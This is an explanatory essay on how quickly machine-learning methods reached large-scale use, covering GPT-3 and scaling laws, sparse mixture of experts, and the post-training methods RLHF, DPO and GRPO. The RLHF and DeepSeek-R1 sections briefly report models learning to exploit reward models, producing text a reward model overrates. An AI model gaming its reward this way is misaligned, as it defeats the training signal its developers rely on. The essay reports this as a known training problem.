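With OpenAI's estimate, GPT-3 used about 14,000 times as much compute as the 2017 transformer. AlphaGo Zero had already used about 7,000 times as much as the transformer that same year, and GPT-3 used about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from giving language models as much compute as a Go program had already received. Both 2017 projects belonged to Alphabet.

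The comparison is imperfect because training a large language model is harder to spread across many chips than training AlphaGo Zero was. AlphaGo Zero spent much of its compute playing games against itself, and separate games can run on separate chips with little communication. GPT-3's parameters do not fit in the memory of one GPU, so OpenAI had to split both the layers and the individual matrix multiplications across many GPUs, on a fast cluster that Microsoft supplied. A company that decided in late 2017 to train GPT-3 would have had the money and chips but would have needed to write much of the software first.

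That work might have taken about a year, but it does not explain why nobody seemed in a hurry to start. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that many other applications at AlphaGo Zero's scale were already possible. Even in 2019, one of its own largest training runs was for OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. *Training cluster size* puts that run at 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, about 125 times the figure for BERT. Go and Dota 2 offered a clear goal, which was to beat the world's best players. Until 2019, there was little evidence that a much larger language model would be worth the money.

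### What gave OpenAI a reason to scale up

GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. It could still attempt tasks it had not been trained for, such as translation or answering questions, if the user described the task in the input.

GPT-2 was not good at answering questions. Brown and colleagues report that it answered 4% of questions correctly on Natural Questions, a test built from real search queries. On a test of conversational question answering, it was more than 35 points behind the best specialized systems by 2020. GPT-2 showed that a language model could pick up general skills, but it did not show that more compute would make those skills useful.

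Researchers disagreed about whether making models larger would keep improving them. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model must use a whole passage to predict its last word, going from 8 to 17 billion parameters had raised the best score by just 1.5%. One group concluded from this that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward".

OpenAI had better evidence. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published in January 2020, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They measured the loss L, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss followed three simple formulas, known as scaling laws:

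L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and positions. D is the number of training tokens, and C is the compute in petaflop/s-days. Each formula applies when the other two quantities do not limit the model's performance.

The exponents are small, so modest improvements require large increases in scale. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%, and multiplying the compute by ten lowers it by 11%. The formulas were valuable because they held across more than six orders of magnitude and showed no sign of levelling off at the top. A company could fit the curve to cheap training runs and estimate how well an expensive one would perform before paying for it.

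Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and data. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27, where C is the amount of compute. With ten times the compute, the best model was therefore about five times as large and trained on about twice as much data. The model's shape had little effect, since a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 layers. OpenAI therefore did not need a new design, and GPT-3 has the same architecture as GPT-2 apart from a change to the attention pattern in some layers.

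OpenAI tested the prediction with GPT-3, training eight models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The loss stayed close to the expected curve for another two orders of magnitude of compute. Task performance also improved. On LAMBADA, the largest model scored 86.4% with a few examples in its input, compared with a previous record of 68.0%.

Experiments on small models would not have revealed GPT-3's main ability, learning a task from examples in its input. Giving examples of the LAMBADA task in the input lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised GPT-3's by 10%. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues could demonstrate the value of residual connections on two GPUs. Demonstrating GPT-3's main ability required much more hardware, which is probably one reason the transformer took longer than residual connections to reach the largest training runs.

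In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues cite the scaling laws as their reason for training much larger models on fewer tokens than was usual. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also traces models like GPT-3 to these laws. All ten people who wrote the scaling-laws paper also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. The two papers came out only four months apart, so OpenAI must have been acting on the scaling results before it published them.

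The scaling laws seem to have mattered because they convinced a group that already had GPT-2, access to a large cluster and a willingness to bet on size. Researchers at Baidu had reported similar power laws for LSTM language models in December 2017, but no company responded by building a giant model. The laws' advice about model size was wrong. Later work, summarized by Gundlach and colleagues, found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, so GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

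Even then, few people outside OpenAI were convinced. Branwen had suspected that the curves would begin to bend before 100 billion parameters. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes very little interest from researchers when GPT-3 appeared. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), an account of a later workshop on GPT-3, quotes some participants who found it remarkable that the model's new abilities had come merely from greater size and more data.

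### Whether 2017 is a fair starting date

One objection to the three-year figure is that the transformer largely combined existing parts. Attention dates from 2014, residual connections from 2015 and layer normalization from 2016. *Attention Is All You Need* credits several earlier papers that used self-attention for tasks such as reading comprehension and summarizing, and at least one model from 2016 had used attention without a recurrent network. Other teams were also trying to make sequence models more parallel by replacing recurrence with convolutions. Counting from 2017 could therefore leave out years of development, much as counting from 1986 leaves out the earlier history of backpropagation.

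Counting from 2014, attention took 61 months to reach Google Search, 68 to reach GPT-3 and 98 to reach ChatGPT. The lag to GPT-3 is therefore more than five years, compared with three when counting from 2017.

The 2014 attention method was adopted in its own right. Google Translate used it together with LSTMs in September 2016, two years to the month after the preprint. Counting from 2014 to GPT-3 measures the time between one method and the large-scale use of its successor, which is the same mistake as dating DeepMind's Atari program from Q-learning.

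A recurrent translator with attention still has to process its tokens in order. The transformer removed the recurrence, which allowed parallel training on long texts, the property that mattered most for GPT-3. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM appears to grow with compute. BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 all used the 2017 design with modest changes, so its preprint is the first public description of the method that people went on to use.

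Starting the count in 2014 instead of 2017 matters less than the objection suggests. The lag becomes five or six years, which is still only about a quarter of the 23 years for convolutional networks. With either start date, the transformer reached large-scale use no faster than the methods of 2015.

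## Sparse mixture of experts: seven years from the 2017 paper to standard use

In January 2017, Google researchers published the sparse mixture of experts, a way to give a network far more parameters with little extra arithmetic. The transformer paper followed five months later, and Noam Shazeer co-wrote both. The transformer became standard for language models in about two years. The sparse mixture of experts took seven or eight, which makes it the clearest case of slow adoption since 2012.

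### How the router and the experts work

After attention, each layer of a transformer runs a feed-forward network, a short series of matrix multiplications that processes each token separately. These networks hold most of the model's parameters. In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, every token uses all of these parameters.

A mixture-of-experts layer has many feed-forward networks, the experts, and a small router that decides which of them to run. For a token with the vector x, the layer takes four steps:

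1. The router multiplies x by a matrix of learned values, which gives one score for each expert.
2. Softmax turns the scores into weights pᵢ(x).
3. The layer runs x through the k experts with the largest weights and skips the others.
4. It multiplies each result Eᵢ(x) by its weight and adds them up: y = Σ pᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts.

If each token still goes to k experts, doubling the number of experts nearly doubles the layer's parameters but hardly changes the arithmetic per token. The router trains together with the rest of the network, and any specialization among the experts comes from that training, since nobody assigns them subjects.

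DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how large the gap can become. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 61 layers, and all but the first three use experts. Each of those 58 layers has 256 experts, of which the router picks eight for each token, plus one shared expert that every token uses. (DeepSeek-V3 uses a sigmoid function instead of softmax to compute the weights.) A token's vector has 7,168 entries, and each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 values:

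- one expert: 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 ≈ 44 million parameters
- all experts: 257 × 58 × 44 million ≈ 656 billion
- experts that run for one token: 9 × 58 × 44 million ≈ 23 billion

Attention, the three dense layers and the vocabulary add roughly 14 billion parameters, and each token uses nearly all of them. In total, the model has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while a dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much. Meta's dense Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of that and did better overall in DeepSeek's own tests, though some of the gain must have come from better data and other changes besides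 the mixture of experts.

### From the 1991 idea to Google's first large runs

Mixture of experts goes back to a 1991 paper by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton. For two decades, most work on it treated the mixture as the entire model. In 2013 David Eigen and colleagues used mixtures as layers inside a deep network and raised the possibility of skipping some experts in their conclusion.

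In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, again including Hinton, made the skipping work at scale. They placed the experts between LSTM layers and built models with up to 137 billion parameters. In one test, a model with 4,096 experts, four of them active for each word, had 24% lower perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next word) than models using the same amount of arithmetic. The language models in these tests trained on just 16 to 32 GPUs.

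The seven years start with the 2017 paper because it was the first to describe the layer in roughly the form used later. Counting from 1991, when mixture of experts was introduced, would add 26 years, most of them before anyone trained large networks.

| Model | Date | Months after January 2017 | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard (Google) | June 2020 | 41 | 600 billion | 1.5 billion |
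| Switch-C (Google) | January 2021 | 48 | 1.6 trillion | 1.5 billion |
| GLaM (Google) | December 2021 | 59 | 1.2 trillion | 97 billion |
| Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral) | December 2023 | 83 | 47 billion | 13 billion |
| Grok-1 (xAI) | March 2024 | 86 | 314 billion | 79 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 95 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 114 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

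The first two models are enormous by total parameters but not by training compute. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that its model, which translated 100 languages into English, took 22 core-years to train on Google's TPU chips, while the paper's best dense model, with only 2.3 billion parameters, took 235. Switch-C, from *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021), needed about a seventh as much arithmetic per text as T5-XXL, a dense model with 11 billion parameters.

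GLaM is a better candidate for the first large-scale use. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model did about half as much arithmetic per token as GPT-3, took about a third of the energy to train and scored higher on average across 29 language tests. But the largest dense models had grown since GPT-3, and GLaM did about a third as much arithmetic per token as DeepMind's Gopher and less than a fifth as much as Megatron-530B. If the models were trained on similar amounts of text, GLaM was near the largest of its day by the slightly generous standard used for LLaMA. That gives a lag of 59 months from the 2017 paper to first large-scale use.

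### When the method became standard

Sparse models did not spread quickly after GLaM. Du and colleagues wrote that they were "not yet common" in language research, and the best-known early adopter outside Google, the French company Mistral, released Mixtral two years after GLaM. Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker* records that Databricks' DBRX and xAI's Grok-1 followed in March 2024. All three models ran more than a quarter of their parameters for each token, compared with 8% for GLaM and 5.5% for DeepSeek-V3, so these companies began cautiously, with less sparse models.

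Dense models remained strong throughout 2024. When DeepSeek tested DeepSeek-V3 that December, the only open-weight models (those whose trained parameters are public) from other companies in the comparison were Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, both dense. Meta switched to sparse experts with Llama 4 in April 2025. According to *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025), Llama 4 used them in place of dense layers but otherwise kept the standard transformer.

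By 2026, mixture of experts was standard for large open-weight models. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* catalogs dozens of that year's releases up to late November, and every one with more than 33 billion parameters is a mixture of experts. They include DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and 49 billion active, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures* lists at 816 billion parameters and 42 billion active. Mistral trained its trillion-parameter Large 4 from scratch in about two months on 4,000 GPUs, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026).

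Sparse mixture of experts therefore became standard between early 2024 and April 2025. Several companies had adopted it by early 2024, seven years after the paper, and the most prominent holdout adopted it in April 2025, a little over eight years after the paper. The later date fits the definition of standard use better, since many competing models in 2024 were still dense. Both dates are based on open-weight models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may have switched earlier in models whose designs they keep private.

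### Uneven load

Without constraints, the router sends most tokens to a few experts. Shazeer and colleagues found that this imbalance reinforces itself, because the experts that receive more tokens train faster and the router then selects them even more often. The chips that hold these experts fall behind while others sit idle, and the rarely used experts learn little.

The early remedy was an auxiliary loss, a penalty for imbalance that training tries to reduce along with the prediction error. Fedus and colleagues used

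penalty = α · N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average weight the router gives it, and α is 0.01. With four experts and a perfectly even load, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 1/4, and the penalty is α. If one expert takes every token with full weight, the penalty is 4α.

Google's models also capped the number of tokens per expert. If a token's experts were full, it skipped the layer, and the residual connection carried it forward unchanged. The cap existed partly because Google's chips needed arrays of fixed size. MegaBlocks, a set of GPU routines from 2023, made the cap unnecessary. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) explains that MegaBlocks treats the experts' work as one large sparse multiplication, in which each expert can receive a different number of tokens.

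A strong penalty makes the router spread tokens evenly even where an uneven choice would give better predictions. In 2024 DeepSeek found a way to do almost entirely without the penalty. DeepSeek-V3 adds a bias to each expert's score when choosing the top eight. After every training step, the program lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underloaded ones by the same amount.

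Suppose experts A and B score 0.62 and 0.59 for the last place. If A has been overloaded for 50 steps, its bias is −0.05 and its adjusted score is 0.57, so B gets the token. The layer still weights B's output by its original score, so the bias affects only which experts run. DeepSeek kept only a very small penalty against extreme imbalance within a single text, and no token skipped a layer during training.

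### Traffic between chips and missing software

A large model has to spread its experts over many chips, so at each expert layer, every token's vector must travel to the chips that hold the experts chosen for it and back. Shazeer and colleagues warned that a GPU cluster's arithmetic capacity can be thousands of times that of the network between its chips.

Splitting up the tokens also leaves each expert with too little work to use a chip efficiently. If each token in a batch of 100,000 goes to four of 4,096 experts, each expert gets about 98 tokens on average. In 2017 Google solved this by pooling the batches from all the chips before sending tokens to the experts. In 2021 Fedus and colleagues cut the traffic by using one expert per token, although Shazeer had earlier supposed that a router had to compare at least two experts to learn.

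DeepSeek went back to using several experts for each token and instead reduced the time lost to communication. Without special measures, communication in DeepSeek-V3 would have taken about as long as the arithmetic. The company sent each token to at most four machines, each with eight GPUs, and scheduled the work so that nearly all the communication for one group of tokens happened while the chips processed another.

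All of these solutions required software that most developers did not have. Lepikhin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that PyTorch and a similar library, TensorFlow, lacked efficient support for splitting a model across chips. They extended Google's compiler, the program that translates code into chip instructions, so that a developer could mark how to divide a few arrays and the compiler would handle the rest. This helped Google, which used it on TPUs, but companies with GPUs had to wait for tools such as MegaBlocks or write their own, as DeepSeek did for both training and serving. Smaller groups waited longer. The research institute Ai2 released open software for training mixtures of experts in the trillion-parameter range only in October 2026 (Wiggers, 2026, *Introducing Olmo-core 3*).

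### Unstable training

A small change in a router score can send a token to a different expert, so rounding errors matter more than in a dense model. When Fedus and colleagues trained a model entirely in a fast 16-bit number format, training failed. Using 32 bits only inside the router made training stable and kept the 16-bit speed of 1,390 examples a second, compared with 1,160 when the entire model used 32 bits.

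This did not work for every model. Switch-XXL, which had fewer parameters than Switch-C but did about seven times as much arithmetic per text, was still sometimes unstable, and Fedus and colleagues called the problem unsolved. For GLaM, Google skipped updates that contained invalid numbers and returned to an earlier saved copy of the model when training went badly wrong.

Instability was still discouraging companies from using mixture of experts in July 2024, when Meta said it had chosen a dense design for Llama 3 "to maximize training stability". Five months later, DeepSeek reported that it had trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, without any rollbacks. No single fix clearly explains this. DeepSeek had already tested its expert design in DeepSeek-V2, and it kept the router and other sensitive parts in higher precision, much as Fedus and colleagues had done.

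### Memory for idle experts

Skipping an expert saves arithmetic but no memory, because the next token may need that expert. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, Mixtral does the arithmetic of a 13-billion-parameter model but takes up the memory of a 47-billion-parameter one. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 needs 671 gigabytes, too much for eight 80-gigabyte GPUs.

A company with many users can spread this cost. DeepSeek serves the model in units of at least 32 GPUs for reading users' inputs and 320 for writing answers. In the larger units, each GPU holds one expert from each layer, and requests from many users keep it busy. The software also makes extra copies of the most heavily used experts and periodically updates which ones it copies, for example every ten minutes.

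A single user running a model on one machine gets none of these benefits, which is probably why companies still release dense models of up to 33 billion parameters, though Raschka also lists many small mixtures of experts.

### Doubts about the savings

Even a company able to do the engineering had reason to hesitate. *Switch Transformers* says few people tried sparse models partly because dense ones were successful: making them bigger kept working, and chips and software had developed around them.

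Published evidence also weakened the case for such a difficult change, because it suggested that the benefit would shrink as models grew. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) found that adding experts improved every model tested, but improved larger models less. The study still predicted a gain for models beyond 900 billion parameters and called for faster adoption.

In February 2024, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*: the efficiency advantage over dense models grows with model size and training budget. They varied the amount of training text and the size of the experts, whereas the earlier study had used a fixed dataset, according to *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025). If they are right, developers had the least reason to adopt the method when models were small, and more reason as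 training runs grew. But Mixtral had already been released, so this result can't have started the shift to mixture of experts.

### First use at one lab and spread between labs

Many of the usual explanations for short lags applied to this method from the start. Google invented it, and its parent company, Alphabet, had enough compute in 2017 to train AlphaGo Zero. A large research community could read the paper, and the first tests needed only a few dozen GPUs. The transformer came from the same company in the same year and reached large-scale use in about half the time, so neither the period nor the company explains the difference.

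One reply is that Google used the method early, and that most of the delay was in its spread to other organizations. The time to first use depends on whether the inventors' own company can make the method work, while the time to spread depends on whether outsiders can rebuild it and have a reason to. GLaM came 59 months after the 2017 paper. Mixtral came 24 months after GLaM, and Llama 4 came 40 months after GLaM. If Google's first use is instead taken to be GShard, which had a huge number of parameters but little training compute, more than half of the total delay came after that first use.

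The method did spread slowly after its first large-scale use, but the interval between the 2017 paper and that first use was not short either. Even the 41 months to GShard are longer than the transformer's 28 to 31, and the 59 months to GLaM are about six times the lags of batch normalization and residual connections. Alphabet was also not yet convinced of the method in 2021, since its subsidiary DeepMind announced Gopher, a dense model, in the same month as GLaM.

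The second interval probably depended on how much outsiders had to build. They could adopt residual connections, and later FlashAttention, with almost no work. A company that wanted a large mixture of experts in 2021 had to solve the load, traffic and stability problems on its own hardware, while a dense model of the same cost needed none of that work. Even so, the eight years to Llama 4 are less than half the 18 the LSTM took to reach its first large-scale use.

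## Three post-training methods: RLHF, DPO and GRPO

A mixture of experts is much harder to build than a residual connection, so the difference in how long they took to reach large-scale use may have little to do with when they were published. Comparing methods that do similar work is fairer. Three such methods are used in post-training, which turns a text predictor such as GPT-3 into an assistant or a reasoning model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took about five years to go from its first preprint to large-scale use, direct preference optimization (DPO) took about one year, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) took about eleven months.

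The time from publication to large-scale use appears to have fallen steeply between 2017 and 2025, but the three methods are not directly comparable. RLHF required an entirely new pipeline, while DPO and GRPO replaced parts of one that already worked.

### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. The reward is easy to define in Go, where the program can be rewarded for winning, but nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is.

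*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, June 2017) showed how to learn the reward from people. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games or simulated robots and picked the better clip in each pair. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. Reinforcement learning then trained the player or robot to score well with the reward model. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

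The reward model gives each clip or answer a score r, and the difference between two scores sets the odds that a person prefers one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

A response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a 2-point lead raises that to 88%. Chess ratings also convert differences in score into chances of winning. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices people made.

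For a language model, the next stage maximizes this score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. The model being trained gives that answer probability π(y|x), and a frozen copy from before this stage gives it π_ref(y|x). The penalty, with strength β, grows as the model shifts toward answers that the copy would rarely produce. Without it, the model can learn to produce odd text that the reward model overrates because it was not trained on anything similar.

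OpenAI maximized R with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a 2017 algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. PPO also trains a value network, which estimates the reward to expect from a half-finished answer.

### From Atari games to ChatGPT

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) extended the 2017 method to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The method worked well for style. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations of a text to the original model's 86% of the time.

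The summaries were disappointing. Models trained on 60,000 comparisons mostly copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some labelers used copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. On one of the two summarization tasks, the researchers and labelers chose the same summary out of four only 46% of the time.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues instructed their labelers more closely and used models built like GPT-3, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller model's summaries of Reddit posts to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did even better, which suggested that the method would benefit from larger models.

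OpenAI then applied it to GPT-3 itself. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the result InstructGPT and trained it in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors supplied good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from the rankings.
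3. PPO trained the model from step 1 against the reward model on 31,000 prompts.

Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since an order of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (±3 points), and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (step 1) accounts for part of the gain, and PPO improved the results further.

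The test somewhat favored InstructGPT because the prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT models. But the preferences hardly changed when the prompts were ones customers had submitted to GPT-3, or when the judges had produced none of the training data.

### When RLHF reached large-scale use

According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), this training took less than 2% of the compute used to train the original model, so the run can't be near the largest of its day on its own. The criterion is workable if it counts from when a developer first applied the method to a model that was near the largest. When OpenAI announced the InstructGPT results in January 2022, GPT-3 was 20 months old and no longer the largest model, but it was close enough. Using January 2022 gives RLHF a lag of 55 months.

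The date of the first product is less certain. In the same announcement, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default in its API, through which other companies use its models, and said they had been in beta for more than a year. But the early beta models were trained only on human demonstrations, and according to a footnote, the newly deployed ones used a "slightly different training method".

OpenAI explained the difference months later. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the API model text-davinci-002 was trained with a supervised procedure called FeedME, and that only its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with reinforcement learning using PPO. Scale AI, which supplied the human feedback, dates text-davinci-003 to 28 November 2022 in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*

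ChatGPT launched two days later, on 30 November (The Decoder, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*). OpenAI (2022) described its training as RLHF with PPO, using the same methods as InstructGPT. The lag to a product with millions of users is therefore 65 months. If the API announcement is accurate, the lag to first deployment is ten months shorter.

### DPO: training on the comparisons directly

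DPO does without both the reward model and reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that RLHF's objective has an exact solution. For any reward r, the model that achieves the highest average R is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that rises with its reward, and Z(x) makes the results add up to 1. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so estimating it is too expensive to be practical. But the formula can be turned around to express the reward through the model's own probabilities:

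r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

A person's choice between two answers to the same prompt depends only on the difference between their rewards. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a loss without a reward model in it:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Before training, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one raises σ to 0.53 and lowers the loss to 0.63. Training makes the largest corrections on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

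DPO is simpler in practice than RLHF with PPO, which involves up to four networks: the model, its frozen copy, the reward model and the value network. DPO needs only the first two. It trains on a fixed list of comparisons, as in ordinary supervised learning, so the model doesn't have to generate answers during training.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of a text better than PPO and matched or beat it on summaries and single-turn dialogue. This was good evidence about small models in May 2023, but a company such as Meta still needed to know whether the result held for much larger ones.

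Mistral used DPO for the chat version of Mixtral in December 2023, seven months after the preprint, but Mixtral was much smaller than the largest models of its day. Meta used DPO for Llama 3.1, which was among the largest models when it was released in July 2024. That is a lag of 14 months, or 11 if counted to the smaller Llama 3 models of April 2024. Meta reported in its paper on the Llama 3 family that it had also tried PPO, but that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better.

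### GRPO: comparing answers within a group

A computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming, so it makes sense to let the model attempt many problems and learn from the results. GRPO keeps reinforcement learning for this purpose but removes PPO's value network. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath*, a February 2024 paper about a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics.

PPO uses the value network to judge whether a reward was better than expected. The network is typically about as large as the language model. It is also hard to train, because it has to make a prediction at every token while the reward usually arrives only after the last one. GRPO instead samples a group of G answers to the same question and takes their average reward as the expectation:

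Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i, and std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model gives 16 answers and four are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. GRPO also keeps PPO's limit on each update and penalizes drift from a reference model.

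GRPO removes the need for one of three sets of model weights, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), but it usually needs many more answers per question. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers for each of its roughly 144,000 questions. Its model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

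### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, eleven months after that paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported much larger gains. DeepSeek applied GRPO to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 without first training it on human-approved solutions. A program rewarded the model for correct final answers or code that passed tests, and for putting its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

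The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. The model's answers grew longer over the 10,400 training steps, as it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, another round of supervised training and a second round of reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the supervised round used about 800,000 samples. The second reinforcement learning round also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, much as RLHF does.

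The AIME score hardly changed, at 79.8%, but the rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, rose from 1,444 to 2,029. The score on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with another model's, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. However, the additional stages lowered the score on a Chinese mathematics olympiad from 88.1% to 78.8%.

These results are weak evidence that GRPO is better than PPO. In 2024, GRPO raised the score on MATH by only five points. The 2025 model had almost 100 times as many parameters, could give answers up to 64 times as long, and was trained with rewards from reliable checks. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the success to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute.

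R1 counts as large-scale use because DeepSeek offered it in a free chat app that gained millions of users within weeks. It would not qualify by training compute, because its base model, DeepSeek-V3, took less than a tenth as much as Llama 3.1. DeepSeek had used GRPO on earlier models, including the chat version of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Treating that version as the first large-scale use would shorten the lag by about a month.

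### What has changed in GRPO since

Other groups took up GRPO quickly. By March 2025, the review *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) had described SWE-RL, a Meta system that used GRPO to learn to repair software. Its reward measured how closely a proposed fix matched the programmers' actual fix, and the system solved 41.0% of the problems in a human-verified test. In January 2026, *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), a paper on teaching language models to play Go, called GRPO "widely used". By then, 23 months after it was first described, GRPO was probably standard for open-weight reasoning models.

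Researchers started to modify GRPO almost as quickly, partly for reasons visible in its formulas. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes extra weight. A single correct answer among 16 gets an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1.0 when half are correct. The original version also averages over the tokens of each answer, so a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens gets a quarter of the penalty per token that one of 1,000 tokens gets, which does little to discourage rambling.

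DAPO, which ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in March 2025, skips questions whose answers are all right or all wrong and gives every token equal weight. It also drops the penalty for drifting from the reference model. By June, *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025) had cited both DAPO and another GRPO variant, Adaptive Group Policy Optimization. In July, Alibaba introduced GSPO, which limits changes in the probability of the whole answer instead of each token, partly because token-level limits made training unstable for mixture-of-experts models.

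Despite these changes, two papers from May 2026 still use the group comparison to compute the advantage, as DeepSeek did in 2024. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which adapts the method to models that use tools, leaves out the drift penalty, while *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) keeps it. In published research, then, GRPO has become a family of closely related methods. The leading American companies disclose too little about their training for outsiders to tell whether they use any of these methods.

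### A new pipeline and two replacement parts

| Method | First preprint | First large-scale use | Lag in months | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | InstructGPT, January 2022, or ChatGPT, November 2022 | 55 or 65 | The whole pipeline |
| DPO | May 2023 | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 14 | The loss function |
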